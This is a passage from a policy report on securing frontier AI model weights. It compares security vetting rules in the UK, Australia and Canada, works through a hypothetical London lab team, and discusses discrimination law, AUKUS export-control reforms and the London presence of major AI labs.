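RAND's report on model weights recommended measures against all three weaknesses, including physical limits on bandwidth and hardware that protects weights in use. Its security levels describe the attackers a lab can probably stop, whereas the government schemes mostly count controls, so matching them is a rough judgement. A lab that fully applied DCC Level 1 might be between SL1 and SL2, able to stop amateurs and some professionals. Levels 2 and 3 look closer to SL2, with some features that would also help against the criminal groups and insiders covered by SL3. The Essential Eight might also approach SL2, but only on the systems it covers. Canada's Level 1 seems nearer to SL1.

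Even DCC Level 3, which the ministry calls "Expert", therefore looks well short of SL4, the level meant to withstand standard operations by the leading state cyber agencies. The British standard is a minimum, and the ministry can demand more in a particular contract. For example, it could use a security aspects letter to require a bandwidth cap on a model that a lab had adapted with SECRET data. The lab's commercial model would still have only the general controls, unless the lab chose to cap it too.

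## Nationality and residency rules in security vetting

Cyber controls do little to stop an engineer from leaking a model's weights if her job already lets her read them. Governments deal with that risk partly through security vetting. Many AI researchers work outside the country where they were born, so a lab that wants classified work needs to know which of its staff could pass vetting.

Security vetting can involve three separate rules that people often confuse. A citizenship rule limits who may hold a clearance. A residence rule requires applicants to have lived long enough in places where officials can check their history. A nationality limit on particular material stops some cleared people from reading it. A British researcher just back from ten years in California could meet the citizenship rule but fail the residence rule for lack of recent history in Britain. A German who has lived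 in London since 2014 could not read a document marked for British eyes only, even with enough history there to meet the residence rule.

### Vetting levels

United Kingdom Security Vetting (UKSV), part of the Cabinet Office, does most British vetting. The Australian Government Security Vetting Agency handles most clearances in Australia, and the domestic intelligence service, ASIO, has been taking over the highest level. In Canada, the Contract Security Program (CSP) screens contractors' staff with help from the police and the Canadian Security Intelligence Service.

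| Level | Main access | History or residence expected | Citizenship |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK: Baseline Personnel Security Standard (BPSS) | OFFICIAL | 3 years' employment history | Right to work in the UK |
| UK: Counter Terrorist Check (CTC) | People, places and material that terrorists might target | 3 years in the UK | No general rule |
| UK: Security Check (SC) | SECRET | Usually 5 years in the UK | No general rule |
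| UK: Developed Vetting (DV) | TOP SECRET | Up to 10 years in the UK | No general rule |
| Australia: Baseline | PROTECTED | 5 years' checkable history | Australian, unless waived |
| Australia: Negative Vetting 1 (NV1) | SECRET | 10 years' checkable history | Australian, unless waived |
| Australia: Negative Vetting 2 (NV2) | TOP SECRET | 10 years' checkable history | Australian, unless waived |
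| Australia: Positive Vetting | The most restricted TOP SECRET material | At least 10 years' checkable history | Australian |
| Canada: Reliability | Protected A and B | 5 years' verifiable history | No general rule |
| Canada: Secret and Top Secret | Secret; Top Secret | 10 years' verifiable history | No general rule |

Australia is replacing Positive Vetting with a clearance called TOP SECRET-Privileged Access, which ASIO grants. The British and Canadian entries for citizenship give the general rules, but a particular job or contract can have stricter ones.

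The employer carries out the Baseline Personnel Security Standard (BPSS) check, which is not a formal clearance. The UK government's *National security vetting* page lists what each higher level adds. For Security Check (SC) clearance, officials search criminal and MI5 records and check the applicant's credit history. For Developed Vetting (DV), they also review the applicant's finances in full and interview the applicant and referees. The applicant's interview usually lasts about three hours and covers family, money, drugs, travel and general political views, according to UK Security Vetting's *United Kingdom Security Vetting* guide.

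SC is also for people who never handle SECRET files but could "directly or indirectly bring about the same degree of damage". An engineer who can copy the weights of a dangerous model might fit that description. British officials could therefore have grounds to vet some lab staff without first classifying the model, which would avoid one of the main obstacles to using the clearance system for AI labs. But a researcher cannot apply without a sponsor, who has to confirm that the role needs clearance. The government department responsible for the post sets that requirement, and no department has an obvious reason to set one for a purely commercial job.

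### Citizenship as a condition of clearance

Britain has no general rule that only citizens can hold a clearance. Officials do consider an applicant's nationality and overseas connections, especially with countries that have difficult relations with the UK. But UK Security Vetting's *Vetting explained* adds that "relatively few posts are reserved to UK nationals these days".

Those reserved posts fall mostly under civil service law. The intelligence agencies reserve their posts for British nationals, and other departments can reserve particularly sensitive ones. A lab's engineers are not civil servants, so these rules would not apply to them directly, though a department could write a similar limit into a contract. The Ministry of Defence's rules for cleared sites would still require the lab's facility and personnel security controllers to be British.

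Britain is stricter about secrets that belong to other countries or to international bodies. Under the UK government's *Vetting process for accessing International Classified Information* (2021), officials can consider vetting a contractor's British employees for any international classified contract covered by a security agreement. They can consider non-British employees only for NATO contracts, and only if those employees work for a UK-based contractor and have lived in the UK continuously for the past five years. An Indian researcher in London might therefore get SC for a British project, but under this guidance she could not be considered for clearance to work on a classified Australian one.

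Australia's Protective Security Policy Framework requires applicants for a security clearance to be Australian citizens with a checkable background. The head of the sponsoring government agency can waive either condition if the agency has an exceptional business need and accepts the risk. A waiver applies only to one role and for a limited time.

A private firm cannot grant a waiver itself, so a Sydney lab that wanted to put a French researcher on a SECRET project would have to persuade the Department of Defence that it needed her in particular. The lab could make that case more easily for one leading specialist than for half a team.

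Canada's rules are closer to Britain's. According to the Government of Canada's *Security clearance request process* page, officials may ask applicants born abroad for immigration documents. For most AI researchers, accounting for the years they spent in other countries would be more demanding.

### Residence and checkable history

Vetting officials ask about residence because their checks depend on records. MI5 and British credit agencies will probably have few records on someone who arrived last year, so a clean result would be very weak evidence that the person is suitable for clearance.

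The Cabinet Office's *HMG Personnel Security Controls* (2018) says applicants may need between three and ten years of UK residence, depending on the level. A minister confirmed the three-year figure for CTC in July 2025, in an answer republished as Parallel Parliament's *Civil Servants* (2025). For SC, the job board Security Cleared Jobs lists a requirement of five continuous years immediately before the application, which matches the official period for NATO contracts. The top of the Cabinet Office's range, ten years, presumably applies to DV.

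These periods are somewhat flexible. The Cabinet Office says that a lack of UK residence is not necessarily a bar, and that the person deciding must consider what checks are possible. An applicant who spent four years in London and six in Canada might do better than one who spent those six years in a country that will not answer British enquiries.

The Government of Canada requires any applicant who has lived outside the country for six consecutive months or more during the period it checks to account for that time.

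The Government of Canada's *Out-of-country verification scenario* follows a fictional employee who needs Secret clearance after living in the United States, Belgium and Saudi Arabia. He sends his fingerprints to the FBI for an American police certificate and pays a certified translator for the Belgian one. Saudi Arabia refuses to give him a certificate, so he must prove the refusal and ask the Contract Security Program which other documents it will accept. Screening cannot begin until everything arrives, and if officials cannot validate his history, they will deny the clearance.

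An AI researcher who took a first degree in Beijing, a doctorate in Zurich and a first job in California could face three such requests. A Canadian citizen with the same history would face them too, because the rule depends on where a person has lived.

### Limits attached to the material

A clearance does not entitle its holder to read everything at that level. The owner of a document can mark it for certain nationalities only. Britain uses "UK EYES ONLY" and Australia uses "AUSTEO", short for Australian Eyes Only. In Canada, the contracting department can use the security requirements check list to restrict release to named countries.

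Australia restricts material marked AUSTEO (Australian Eyes Only) to its own citizens, including those who also hold another passport. A foreign citizen who obtains a clearance through a waiver still cannot see it. American export law applies its own nationality tests to some defence technology.

These markings could cause particular trouble for AI work because training combines all the sources in one model. Suppose a ministry gives a lab 1,000 SECRET reports for training, and 20 of them are for British eyes only. Someone might be able to extract parts of those 20 from the finished model, so the ministry might restrict the whole model to British staff. If the project can do without the 20 reports, removing them before training would be simpler.

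### How long vetting takes

Britain publishes targets but no longer publishes actual waiting times. The last target officials disclosed for DV, in the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Developed Vetting (DV) Clearance Applications* (2024), was for UKSV to process 85% of cases within 95 days. The nuclear regulator then aims to make its own final decision within another 95 days, so an applicant in that industry could wait about six months even if both bodies met their targets.

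In November 2025 an MP asked how long vetting takes on average at each clearance level. The minister, Dan Jarvis, replied only that UKSV was meeting its targets and that the government does not otherwise comment on security matters (Parallel Parliament, *Vetting*, 2025). He gave much the same answer in April 2026 to a question about the longest waits (Parallel Parliament, *Defence*, 2026). Applicants therefore cannot verify UKSV's current performance.

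The service has at least recovered from severe delays in 2022. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into the performance of UK Security Vetting* (2023) found that UKSV completed 7% of DV cases within 95 days in April 2022. That September it completed 15% of CTC and SC cases within its 25-day target. By November the shares had risen to 54% and 36% respectively. UKSV then ran a recovery programme, which reached its last milestone in April 2024 (Parallel Parliament's *United Kingdom Security Vetting* (2025)).

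A lab might plan on a month or two for SC and three to six months for DV. The UK government gave roughly these periods in 2021 as approximate minimums, and warned that cases with too little UK residence could take longer. The Institute for Government's *Government security vetting* says DV can take more than six months.

Australia's vetting agency has worked to benchmarks of 20 business days for Baseline, 70 for NV1, 100 for NV2 and 180 for Positive Vetting. The Government of Canada's *Security screening* page gives a range of a few days to several months for screening. Many AI researchers are likely to be among the slower cases, because time spent abroad adds to the documents required.

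British rules may change again. In April 2026 the Prime Minister announced a review of the vetting system after a controversy over Peter Mandelson, a former ambassador to Washington. The UK government's *Vetting Review Terms of Reference* (2026) names Sir Adrian Fulford as chair of the review.

### Where AI researchers come from

Frontier labs do not generally publish the nationalities of their staff, and good figures for offices in London, Sydney or Toronto are scarce. Some recent evidence comes from the United States, where Meta named 11 new researchers when it announced its Superintelligence Lab in 2025. The New York Times reported that November that all 11 were immigrants and seven were born in China.

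Eleven star recruits don't represent the whole industry. An older and broader survey, the think tank MacroPolo's Global AI Talent Tracker, covered researchers who had papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022. Among the top researchers working at American institutions, 38% had earned their first degree in China and 37% in the United States. These figures are out of date because they predate most of the growth of today's labs.

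Neither source measures citizenship. Some of these researchers will have become citizens of the country where they work, and a first degree shows only where someone studied. The figures still suggest that a rule limited to citizens by birth would exclude much of the field, and that accepting naturalised citizens would exclude fewer people, especially over time as more researchers gained citizenship.

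### A London team of 100

Suppose a US-owned lab has 100 researchers in London. The mix below is invented to show how the rules work. Each person's time in the UK has been continuous up to today.

| Nationality | 10 years or more | 5 to 9 years | Under 5 years | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British, including dual nationals | 30 | 4 | 6 | 40 |
| Other European | 6 | 9 | 7 | 22 |
| American, Canadian, Australian or New Zealander | 2 | 4 | 6 | 12 |
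| Chinese | 1 | 5 | 6 | 12 |
| Indian and other | 2 | 5 | 7 | 14 |
| Total | 41 | 27 | 32 | 100 |

The next table assumes the lab has a sponsor and a suitable British contract, and that officials apply the residency requirements of five years for SC and ten for DV without exceptions. "Now" means a person could start vetting today.

| Work | Now | After a wait | Not without becoming British |
|---|---|---|---|
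| SECRET, open to any nationality | 68 | 32 | 0 |
| TOP SECRET, open to any nationality | 41 | 59 | 0 |
| SECRET, British eyes only | 34 | 6 | 60 |
| TOP SECRET, British eyes only | 30 | 10 | 60 |

For ordinary SECRET work, only the residence rule excludes anyone. It delays six British citizens who have recently come home. Six Chinese citizens who have lived in London for at least five years could apply at once. Officials weigh overseas ties case by case, so they might refuse some of the Chinese citizens, but even if they refused all six, 62 people would remain.

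The 32 newcomers would wait up to five years for SC. Someone who arrived a year ago would wait four more years, during which the lab would replace its current models several times. Officials might make an exception for a newcomer whose history they could check abroad. Meanwhile, all 100 could work on OFFICIAL material after passing BPSS. BPSS also permits supervised access to SECRET material in exceptional cases, with written authorisation.

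Limiting material to British eyes rules out more people at the start than requiring a higher clearance. For SECRET work without that limit, 68 people could start now. The number falls to 41 if the work is TOP SECRET, and to 34 if it stays at SECRET but is limited to British eyes.

If the same team worked in Sydney, with 40 Australians in place of the 40 British, the other 60 would need waivers to get any clearance. In Toronto, all 100 could apply for Secret clearance, but the 59 who had lived in Canada for less than ten years would probably need foreign documents.

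### Would vetting drive researchers away?

Critics of clearance rules for AI labs argue that the best researchers would leave. These researchers have many offers, and some would rather move to another lab than answer questions about their debts and relationships. Others could not pass for years, and a lab that divided its staff into cleared and uncleared groups might lose the uncleared staff to rivals in countries without such rules. Losing leading researchers to a foreign competitor could do more damage than the leak the rules were meant to prevent.

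Supporters reply that few people need to handle weights directly. RAND's report on model weights recommends giving fewer people access to them, which a lab can do with software that lets researchers run experiments but not copy the files. If 15 of the 100 people in London needed full access, the lab could choose them from the 68 who could apply for SC now, without dismissing or moving anyone else.

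This reply is fairly convincing for model weights if the 15 people with the right skills are among the 68. In a small specialist team they may not be, because the person who best understands how the lab trains its models might have moved from Toronto recently.

It is much less convincing for the methods behind a model, because many researchers know some of them. The compartmentalisation that RAND proposes would help, but researchers make progress partly by discussing one another's results. A government would have to clear far more than 15 people to protect methods as well as weights, and the critics' argument would then apply to most of the lab.

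Britain normally reviews SC clearances after ten years, or after seven for contractors without a Facility Security Clearance. It reviews DV clearances at least every seven years. The sponsoring organisation owns the clearance, so a researcher who changes employer does not automatically keep it, although officials can sometimes transfer one that is still valid.

### Discrimination law

A lab that chose staff by nationality could break British law. The Equality Act 2010 treats nationality as part of race, and employers cannot normally justify direct race discrimination. Section 192 makes an exception for proportionate action to safeguard national security. Another exception covers discrimination by nationality or residence under legislation, or under arrangements that a minister has approved.

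If a ministry's contract required a London lab to keep foreign staff off a project, the lab would therefore have a fairly strong defence for doing so. A lab that decided on its own to keep all Chinese citizens away from its commercial weights would have a weaker one. It would have to show that its purpose was national security rather than protecting its business, and that banning a whole nationality was proportionate when it could have assessed people individually.

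A residence rule that applied to everyone would be easier to defend. A court could still treat it as indirect discrimination, because it would affect foreign staff more than British staff. An employer can justify that if the rule is a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim.

Ontario's Human Rights Code, which covers most private employers in Toronto, prohibits discrimination by citizenship but allows a citizenship requirement that the law imposes or authorises. In 2023 the province's Court of Appeal restored a ruling against Imperial Oil, which had required job applicants to be able to work permanently in Canada. A Toronto lab that copied government nationality rules without being legally required to could face a similar claim.

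Australian federal law prohibits discrimination by national origin, which courts have distinguished from citizenship. New South Wales law expressly prohibits discrimination by nationality, so a Sydney lab that screened staff by nationality would need to rely on a statutory exception or apply for an exemption.

Vetting officials can also discriminate in how they judge people. The Institute for Government cites a parliamentary committee's finding that most British vetting officers were "still white, male, and middle-aged" and brought a particular outlook to the work. Cabinet Office policy forbids assessors to let personal or cultural bias affect their decisions.

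A lab employee who is denied clearance in Britain can appeal to the organisation that made the decision and then to the independent Security Vetting Appeals Panel. An applicant who has not yet received a job offer has no such right. Officials may withhold their reasons on security grounds, which would make it hard for a foreign researcher to show that nationality was the reason for the refusal.

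## Security agreements between allies and the AUKUS reforms

One country's approval of an engineer or a building does not automatically count in another, so governments sign bilateral security agreements in which each promises to protect the other's classified material and accept the other's clearances. These agreements help officials decide whether to trust a foreign firm with a secret, but export law determines whether the firm may receive controlled technology. Since 2024 the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia have dropped many of the export licences they previously required for trade with one another. Canada has an older and narrower arrangement with the United States.

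### Matching levels and confirming clearances

Britain and Australia first agree which of their classification levels correspond. Both use SECRET and TOP SECRET, but their lower levels do not match one for one. The UK Ministry of Defence's *UK-Australia Arrangements for the Handling and Transmission of Defence Classified Information* (2024) matches both Australia's PROTECTED and its OFFICIAL: Sensitive to Britain's OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE. British suppliers apply some extra safeguards to PROTECTED material, while Australian suppliers treat British OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE material as OFFICIAL: Sensitive, the lower of their two levels. The document follows a 2018 arrangement between the two defence ministries, which they updated in March 2024.

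As a result, a British defence supplier can hold PROTECTED files without a Facility Security Clearance if its staff have passed basic recruitment checks, whereas an Australian firm normally needs DISP membership to work with them. Some other countries are stricter with British material. According to the Ministry of Defence, firms in Greece, Hungary, Israel, the Netherlands and Slovakia need a facility clearance even for OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE.

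The country that created a secret keeps control of it, so the recipient cannot pass it to a third country without permission. The 2018 arrangement now also covers the Australian Signals Directorate and the agency that runs Australia's submarine program. A broader treaty, the UK Government's *Agreement for Defence and Security Cooperation* (2025), replaces one that had been in force since 2014. Britain and Canada have their own industrial security arrangement, and the Ministry of Defence still listed its 2020 notice on that arrangement as current in December 2026. Sharing may still be possible without an agreement, since the Australian Department of Defence's *Defence Security Principles Framework* (2026) has a separate annex for such cases.

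The governments also confirm site and personnel clearances for each other on request. A company can tell a foreign partner that it is cleared, but the partner cannot rely on that statement until its own government has confirmed it with the company's government.

### A British contractor and an Australian subcontractor

Suppose a contractor in Bristol maintains armoured vehicles for the Ministry of Defence. It wants the Adelaide company that predicts vehicle repairs to train its model on SECRET British maintenance records. The Adelaide company already has DISP membership at Level 2, with a room and a network accredited for SECRET.

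The Bristol contractor must consult the ministry's project team before it starts talks with the Adelaide company. To show the company anything marked OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE, the contractor needs approval on form F1686, the ministry's application to subcontract or collaborate on classified work. The application should mention that the talks may lead to work at SECRET. If the Adelaide company needs to see SECRET records during the talks, the project team must first agree in principle. The contractor then sends a full application to the team and a copy to ISAC, the office that clears British defence suppliers.

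Once it is clear from the talks that the Adelaide company can do the job, the contractor submits another F1686 for the work itself. The short overseas form identifies both firms and the site, gives the highest classification the site will receive or produce, and describes the work. The equivalent form for an uncleared British subcontractor also requires details of every director and every holder of more than a fifth of the shares. The overseas form has no questions about the subcontractor's owners, so Britain in effect relies on Australia to have made those checks.

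The ministry will approve the release of SECRET material only if the overseas site has a valid facility clearance. The company's DISP certificate would probably not show that the site has one, so the Australian Department of Defence would have to confirm that the site can hold the records.

If the project team approves, it returns the signed form, sometimes with a letter that limits what the contractor may share. ISAC supplies security conditions for the subcontract, because the British secrecy acts are not a suitable basis for a contract with a foreign firm. The contractor also issues a security aspects letter. ISAC then arranges for the Australian security authority to oversee the work, so Australian officials will normally inspect the room in Adelaide.

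Under the Export Control Joint Unit's *Open General Licence (AUKUS Nations)* (2025), an exporter of SECRET items needs an approved transport plan. To send them electronically, the exporter must also use encryption suited to their classification and get any necessary government clearance for the system.

Visits follow the same government channel. Before a Bristol engineer can see the model running on SECRET data in Adelaide, the British authorities have to confirm her clearance to the Australian ones. Adelaide developers visiting Bristol send a visit request through Australian officials, as any foreign visitor to a cleared British site must. Allied governments generally let one request cover repeated visits over a fixed period, which would suit a software team better than a new application for every trip.

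If the Adelaide company wants to subcontract some of the work to a third firm, it must apply through the Bristol contractor on another F1686. When the work ends, the company must return the classified material unless the ministry agrees otherwise. Returning the maintenance records is simple, but the security aspects letter should also specify whether the company must return or delete the model weights it trained on them.

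### Why a clearance is not an export licence

The Ministry of Defence warns suppliers that F1686 approval is not an export licence. Approval confirms that the customer accepts the arrangement and that the work will happen somewhere secure. Export officials separately decide whether the technology may leave the country, and they could refuse even if the recipient had an excellent security record. A company might also need a licence to export unclassified drone software to a firm that needs no clearance to receive it.

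If the Bristol contractor's vehicles contain American defence technology, the contractor may also need permission from the US government, because the American arms export rules (ITAR) still apply when one foreign company passes that technology to another.

The United States had tried to reduce this burden before AUKUS. Under treaties with Britain and Australia that took effect in 2012 and 2013, approved companies could exchange some defence items without a licence. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Arms Transfer Restrictions and AUKUS Cooperation* cautions that the treaties may not cover all the technology the AUKUS partners want to share.

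### The American exemption

In its defence law for fiscal year 2024, Congress called for a broader exemption. The UK and US governments agreed their part of the arrangement in diplomatic notes in August 2024, which the UK Government (2024) published. The US Department of State's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2024), an interim rule, created the exemption as ITAR section 126.7 from 1 September 2024. The current text comes from the final rule, the US Department of State's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2025), which took effect on 30 December 2025.

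A transfer needs no American licence if it meets these conditions:

- it is to or within the physical territory of Australia, the UK or the US;
- every sender, recipient and broker is an eligible American company registered with the State Department, a national government body of one of the three countries, or an "Authorized User";
- the item is not on the Excluded Technology List;
- its value is below the level at which the department must notify Congress, and the deal does not involve making significant military equipment abroad; and
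- the sender follows the usual ITAR rules on labelling the shipment's destination.

The exemption covers hardware, technical data and expert advice, whether classified or unclassified. It removes the need for a licence, but senders of classified items must still follow their own country's industrial security rules, including its clearance requirements.

British and Australian companies become Authorized Users by signing a set of terms and passing a review involving their own government and the American one. A UK Ministry of Defence team runs the British group, according to the ministry's *AUKUS Authorised User Community guidance note*. Airforce Technology reported early figures of 98 approved British entities, another 171 in the process, and 344 Australian members. By the end of 2025, the State Department counted over 700 Authorized Users across the two countries.

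American companies need only their existing registration, which can include their American subsidiaries. A US lab's London or Sydney subsidiary is a foreign company, so it would have to enrol as an Authorized User itself.

If a British or Australian firm produces a defence item from technical data it received under the exemption, that item is also subject to ITAR when the firm wants to send it elsewhere. A military model trained on such data could well count as a defence item, so the Adelaide company might need American permission to sell its own model to Canada or Japan.

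The 2025 rule added a separate exemption for equipment that supports the three countries' armed forces, including outside their territory. It covers items that originally left the United States with official approval. Contractors can use the exemption only if they have a contract with the forces and work among or alongside them. A lab could perhaps use it to send engineers with a controlled system to a British base in Cyprus, but not to open a commercial office there.

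The Senate Armed Services Committee's *FY26 NDAA Executive Summary* describes a plan to end congressional notification for items covered by the exemption. The State Department kept the value limits in its December text and told companies that the law required them.

### Excluded technology

Items on the Excluded Technology List still need a licence or another exemption. They include missile technology, cluster munitions, nuclear weapons technology, parts unique to the F-22 fighter, much of the know-how behind crewed submarines, and classified systems for electronic warfare and intelligence. The department has promised to review the list every year for the first five years.

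Over three months, the US Department of State compared licence requests for Australia and the UK with the list of technologies excluded from the exemption, and found that the list would have excluded about 18% of the requests. That percentage doesn't measure how important each request was. A company could use the exemption for hundreds of routine parts and still wait for a licence for the one component that made a joint project worthwhile.

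Britain and Australia keep their own excluded lists. Companies asked the three governments to align the lists, but the department replied that they would never match perfectly because each country starts from a different control list. An exporter that sends an item back and forth between countries during a project may have to check it against more than one excluded list.

### Employees with a second nationality

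The American rule that showing technology to a foreign employee can count as an export has long been awkward for British and Australian employers with international staff. The AUKUS reforms added section 126.18(e) for classified items. A British or Australian citizen with a second nationality can receive them without a further licence if they:

- are an Authorized User, or work for one or for a national government body;
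- hold a clearance from one of the three governments equivalent to SECRET or above; and
- are in one of the three countries, or serve in their armed forces.

The rule applies even if the second nationality is that of a country under an American arms embargo. A British-Iranian engineer in London with the right clearance could therefore qualify. A German colleague with the same clearance but no British citizenship could not, although another ITAR exemption might let him see unclassified items. In a lab with many foreign researchers, gaining British or Australian citizenship could matter as much as passing vetting.

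### Changes to dual-use, Australian and British controls

ITAR covers military technology, while the US Commerce Department controls dual-use items, which have both civilian and military applications. Before April 2024, exporters generally needed a licence to send missile-related dual-use items to Australia or the United Kingdom, and could send some less sensitive military items only under a special exception. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security then removed many of these requirements through *Export Control Revisions for Australia, United Kingdom, United States (AUKUS) Enhanced Trilateral* (2024), in parallel with the ITAR reform. This change is simpler to use than the ITAR exemption because exporters do not have to find an Authorized User.

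Australia tightened some controls while relaxing others. Parliament passed the Defence Trade Controls Amendment Act on 27 March 2024, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *Defence Trade Controls Amendment Act 2024 and Defence Trade Legislation Amendment Regulations* (2024). The Australian Government's (2024) regulations under the Act deal with three newly controlled activities: giving listed technology to a foreign person inside Australia, supplying listed goods or technology onward from abroad, and providing related services. An engineer in Sydney may therefore need a permit to show a controlled design to a foreign colleague in the same office, just as she might to email it overseas.

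Most such exchanges with Americans and Britons can go ahead without a licence. The Australian Department of Defence's *Access Types* (2024) describes two kinds of access to this licence-free environment. "Partial" access gives a firm exemptions from Australian law only, while "full" access also lets it use ITAR section 126.7. According to the department's *Export Control Changes Compiled Deep Dive Materials* (2026), the item must not be on Australia's excluded list, and a firm must notify the department online before exporting anything. A lab that planned to share only Australian-made software might need only partial access.

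Britain used an open general licence, a standing permission that companies register to use. It covers most military and dual-use goods, software and technology if the sender and recipient both belong to the authorised community. The sender cannot use it for items that the recipient will build into a product for a fourth country. For classified items, a company also needs F1686 approval, or F680 approval if the export does not support a British defence contract. The Bristol contractor could therefore send its records under this licence once it had F1686 approval, if it and the Adelaide company were both Authorized Users.

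Australian and American firms from the authorised community that operate in Britain can also register, but only to transfer technology in intangible form, such as by email or download. That restriction would hardly matter to an AI company.

The government has revised the licence at least twice since September 2025. The Export Control Joint Unit's *NTE 2025/26* (2025) added exclusions for certain nerve agents and naval nuclear propulsion prototypes. The unit's *NTE 2026/10* (2026) replaced the licence in April 2026 to allow exports to the three countries' armed forces, including when they are deployed. It announced no other change, so the conditions on classified material probably remain.

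### How far the exemption reaches AI

The Excluded Technology List has no entry for AI or model weights. The exemption applies only to items that ITAR controls, and most commercial AI is probably not among them. The table applies the rules to five cases.

| AI product | Likely American control | Can it move under section 126.7? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of a general commercial model | Commerce Department rules, if any | The exemption is not needed |
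| Flight control software that lets military drones swarm | ITAR | Probably |
| Some unclassified software for analysing intelligence | ITAR | Probably |
| A classified version of that software | ITAR | No |
| A new military system in ITAR's catch-all category | ITAR | Only if the State Department designates it as eligible |

In 2024, the US Department of State made two decisions that helped software in particular. It dropped a proposed exclusion for source code, and it removed drone-swarming flight controls from the exclusion for missile technology. If model weights count as software or technical data, companies can presumably share the weights for an eligible system on the same terms.

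Exporters might have read the rules as releasing certain intelligence-analytics software from ITAR, so in August 2026 the US Department of State (2026) issued a notice confirming that the software was still controlled. If a lab adapted a language model to sift intercepted communications, ITAR might therefore control the result too.

ITAR also covers help with military technology, even when no controlled data is transferred. Engineers from an American lab who helped the Australian Army connect a commercial model to a targeting system would probably be providing a "defense service". The exemption would let them do this without a separate agreement if the lab had registered and the system was not excluded. A classified service for a classified intelligence system would still need a separate agreement, even if all the information came from Australia. But the US Department of State added that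 working with classified information does not by itself make a service classified.

Export law currently does little to stop an American lab from sending the weights of its commercial models to these allies. The previous US administration's AI Diffusion Rule would have required licences for some exports of weights from the most advanced closed models. The government never enforced it, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded it in November. The AUKUS exemption would matter to such a lab mainly when the lab adapted a model for military use.

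### What Pillar II has done on AI

The AUKUS countries began joint work on AI under Pillar II, the part of the partnership that covers advanced technology, before any of these reforms. In April 2023 they held a trial at Upavon in Wiltshire, where a mixed group of drones searched for military vehicles. The three countries retrained AI models while the drones were in the air and exchanged models between national systems. That December their defence ministers announced that the countries were putting common AI algorithms on P-8A patrol aircraft to process data from one another's sonobuoys, the floating sensors that listen for submarines.

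These projects suggest that the partners can share working military models. The exemption did not exist until the following year, so the projects are not evidence that it works. The models were built for specific tasks, and a frontier lab would have more to lose by handing over a general model with commercial value.

Some newer cooperation involves only two of the partners. Business Quarter's *UK-US AI partnership targets critical infrastructure* (2026) describes a British-American partnership on AI and autonomy that links the Ministry of Defence's Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce with the Pentagon's digital and AI office. The two governments want systems that work together at sea and in the air, and plan to protect critical infrastructure. The partnership is too new to have shown results.

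### Canada's older exemption

Canada is not a member of AUKUS. In September 2024 the leaders of the three member countries said they were consulting Canada, among others, about joining particular Pillar II projects. Joining a project would not by itself give Canadian companies the AUKUS export exemption.

Canada has an older export exemption than the AUKUS one, and the Controlled Goods Program helps to support it. ITAR section 126.5 lets American companies send certain defence items to Canada without a licence, but only if they are unclassified, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). Canadian firms do not have to become Authorized Users, so this exemption may be easier for a small company to use.

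The State Department declined a request to add Canada to the AUKUS exemption, or at least to align the wording of the AUKUS and Canadian exemptions, because Congress had authorised the new exemption only for Britain and Australia. Canada does share their faster licensing. As far as practicable, the department must decide licence applications within 30 days for exports related to an agreement between the governments, and within 45 days for other exports. These deadlines don't apply to exports that need congressional certification.

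An American lab might have engineers in London, Sydney and Toronto working on the same controlled drone model, but the London engineers could not use section 126.7 to send an update to Toronto. Canada is outside AUKUS but still buys advanced defence technology from its members. BAE Systems Australia is to supply the first stage of Canada's Arctic over-the-horizon radar. McHerron (2026) reports in *Navigating export controls* that this is Australia's largest defence technology export so far.

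### Whether sharing has become faster

Supporters of the reforms can point to growing membership and shorter waits. The State Department expects far fewer licence applications as companies use the exemption instead. Requests for items on the excluded list took an average of 16.6 days to process, well under the legal limits.

Neither figure measures how much technology has moved under the exemption or how much sooner it arrived. Officials also seem to think companies are not using the exemption enough. In February 2026, American and Australian officials exchanged letters encouraging industry to rely on exemptions "rather than defaulting to licence applications". The Australian Department of Defence's *Utilising the AUKUS licence-free environment to support projects under AUKUS* (2026), a factsheet written jointly with the Pentagon, stresses that the letters do not change the law. Companies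 may be applying for licences out of caution, because wrongly relying on an exemption breaks the law, whereas a licence gives them a clear answer in advance.

Critics disagree about whether the reforms go too far or not far enough. *House leaders urge White House to share more tech with Australia, UK* (Robertson, 2024) reports that two senior House Republicans complained in October 2024 that American restrictions could still hinder competition with China. In comments on the interim rule, one respondent called enrolment burdensome, lengthy and inconsistent between countries, and another warned that excluding submarine know-how would disrupt both pillars of AUKUS. The State Department simplified some of the enrolment terms but kept the exclusion, saying officials still needed to review those transfers. Earlier, two people had opposed the whole exemption because they feared it would lead to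 unsecured trade in weapons.

The benefit of enrolling probably depends on how often a company shares controlled technology. A large defence contractor that makes hundreds of eligible transfers a year has a good reason to enrol, but an AI start-up with one British customer might find it quicker to apply for a single licence. The State Department at first fast-tracked every licence application for Britain and Australia, but now fast-tracks only those for exports that cannot use an exemption. The start-up's application could still qualify if its customer was not an Authorized User.

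## A frontier AI lab in London, and the same lab in Sydney and Toronto

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, three leading American developers of frontier AI, have research staff in London. Google DeepMind began there as an independent company, which Google bought in 2014. It employs about 2,000 people in the UK, according to City AM's *OpenAI backs London with hub expansion and new roles*.

OpenAI had about 200 London employees, in jobs from research to sales, when it announced its first permanent office in the city. The office should open in 2027 with room for 544 people, according to RTÉ's *OpenAI to open first permanent London office in 2027*. In February 2026 only about 30 of its London staff were researchers, but OpenAI plans to make the city its largest research hub outside the United States. The company has promised that researchers there will "own key components" of its frontier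 model development (UKTN, 2026).

Anthropic had more than 200 London staff in April 2026 and was taking an office for up to 800, according to City AM's *UK chief executives scramble as Anthropic expands London AI hub*. About 60 of them were AI safety researchers (Mobile World Live's *Anthropic unveils large London office expansion* (2026)). Labs generally do not publish where they keep their model weights or which offices can copy them. But researchers who build parts of a frontier model will know some of the methods used to make it, wherever the weights are kept.

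The labs have a smaller presence in Australia and Canada. OpenAI announced a Sydney office in 2025, and Anthropic signed a memorandum of understanding with the Australian Government in April 2026 (Australian Government, 2026). Google DeepMind has research teams in Toronto and Montreal. Cohere, a Canadian developer also based in Toronto, would not have to explain an American parent company to officials.

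### What the labs have agreed with the British government

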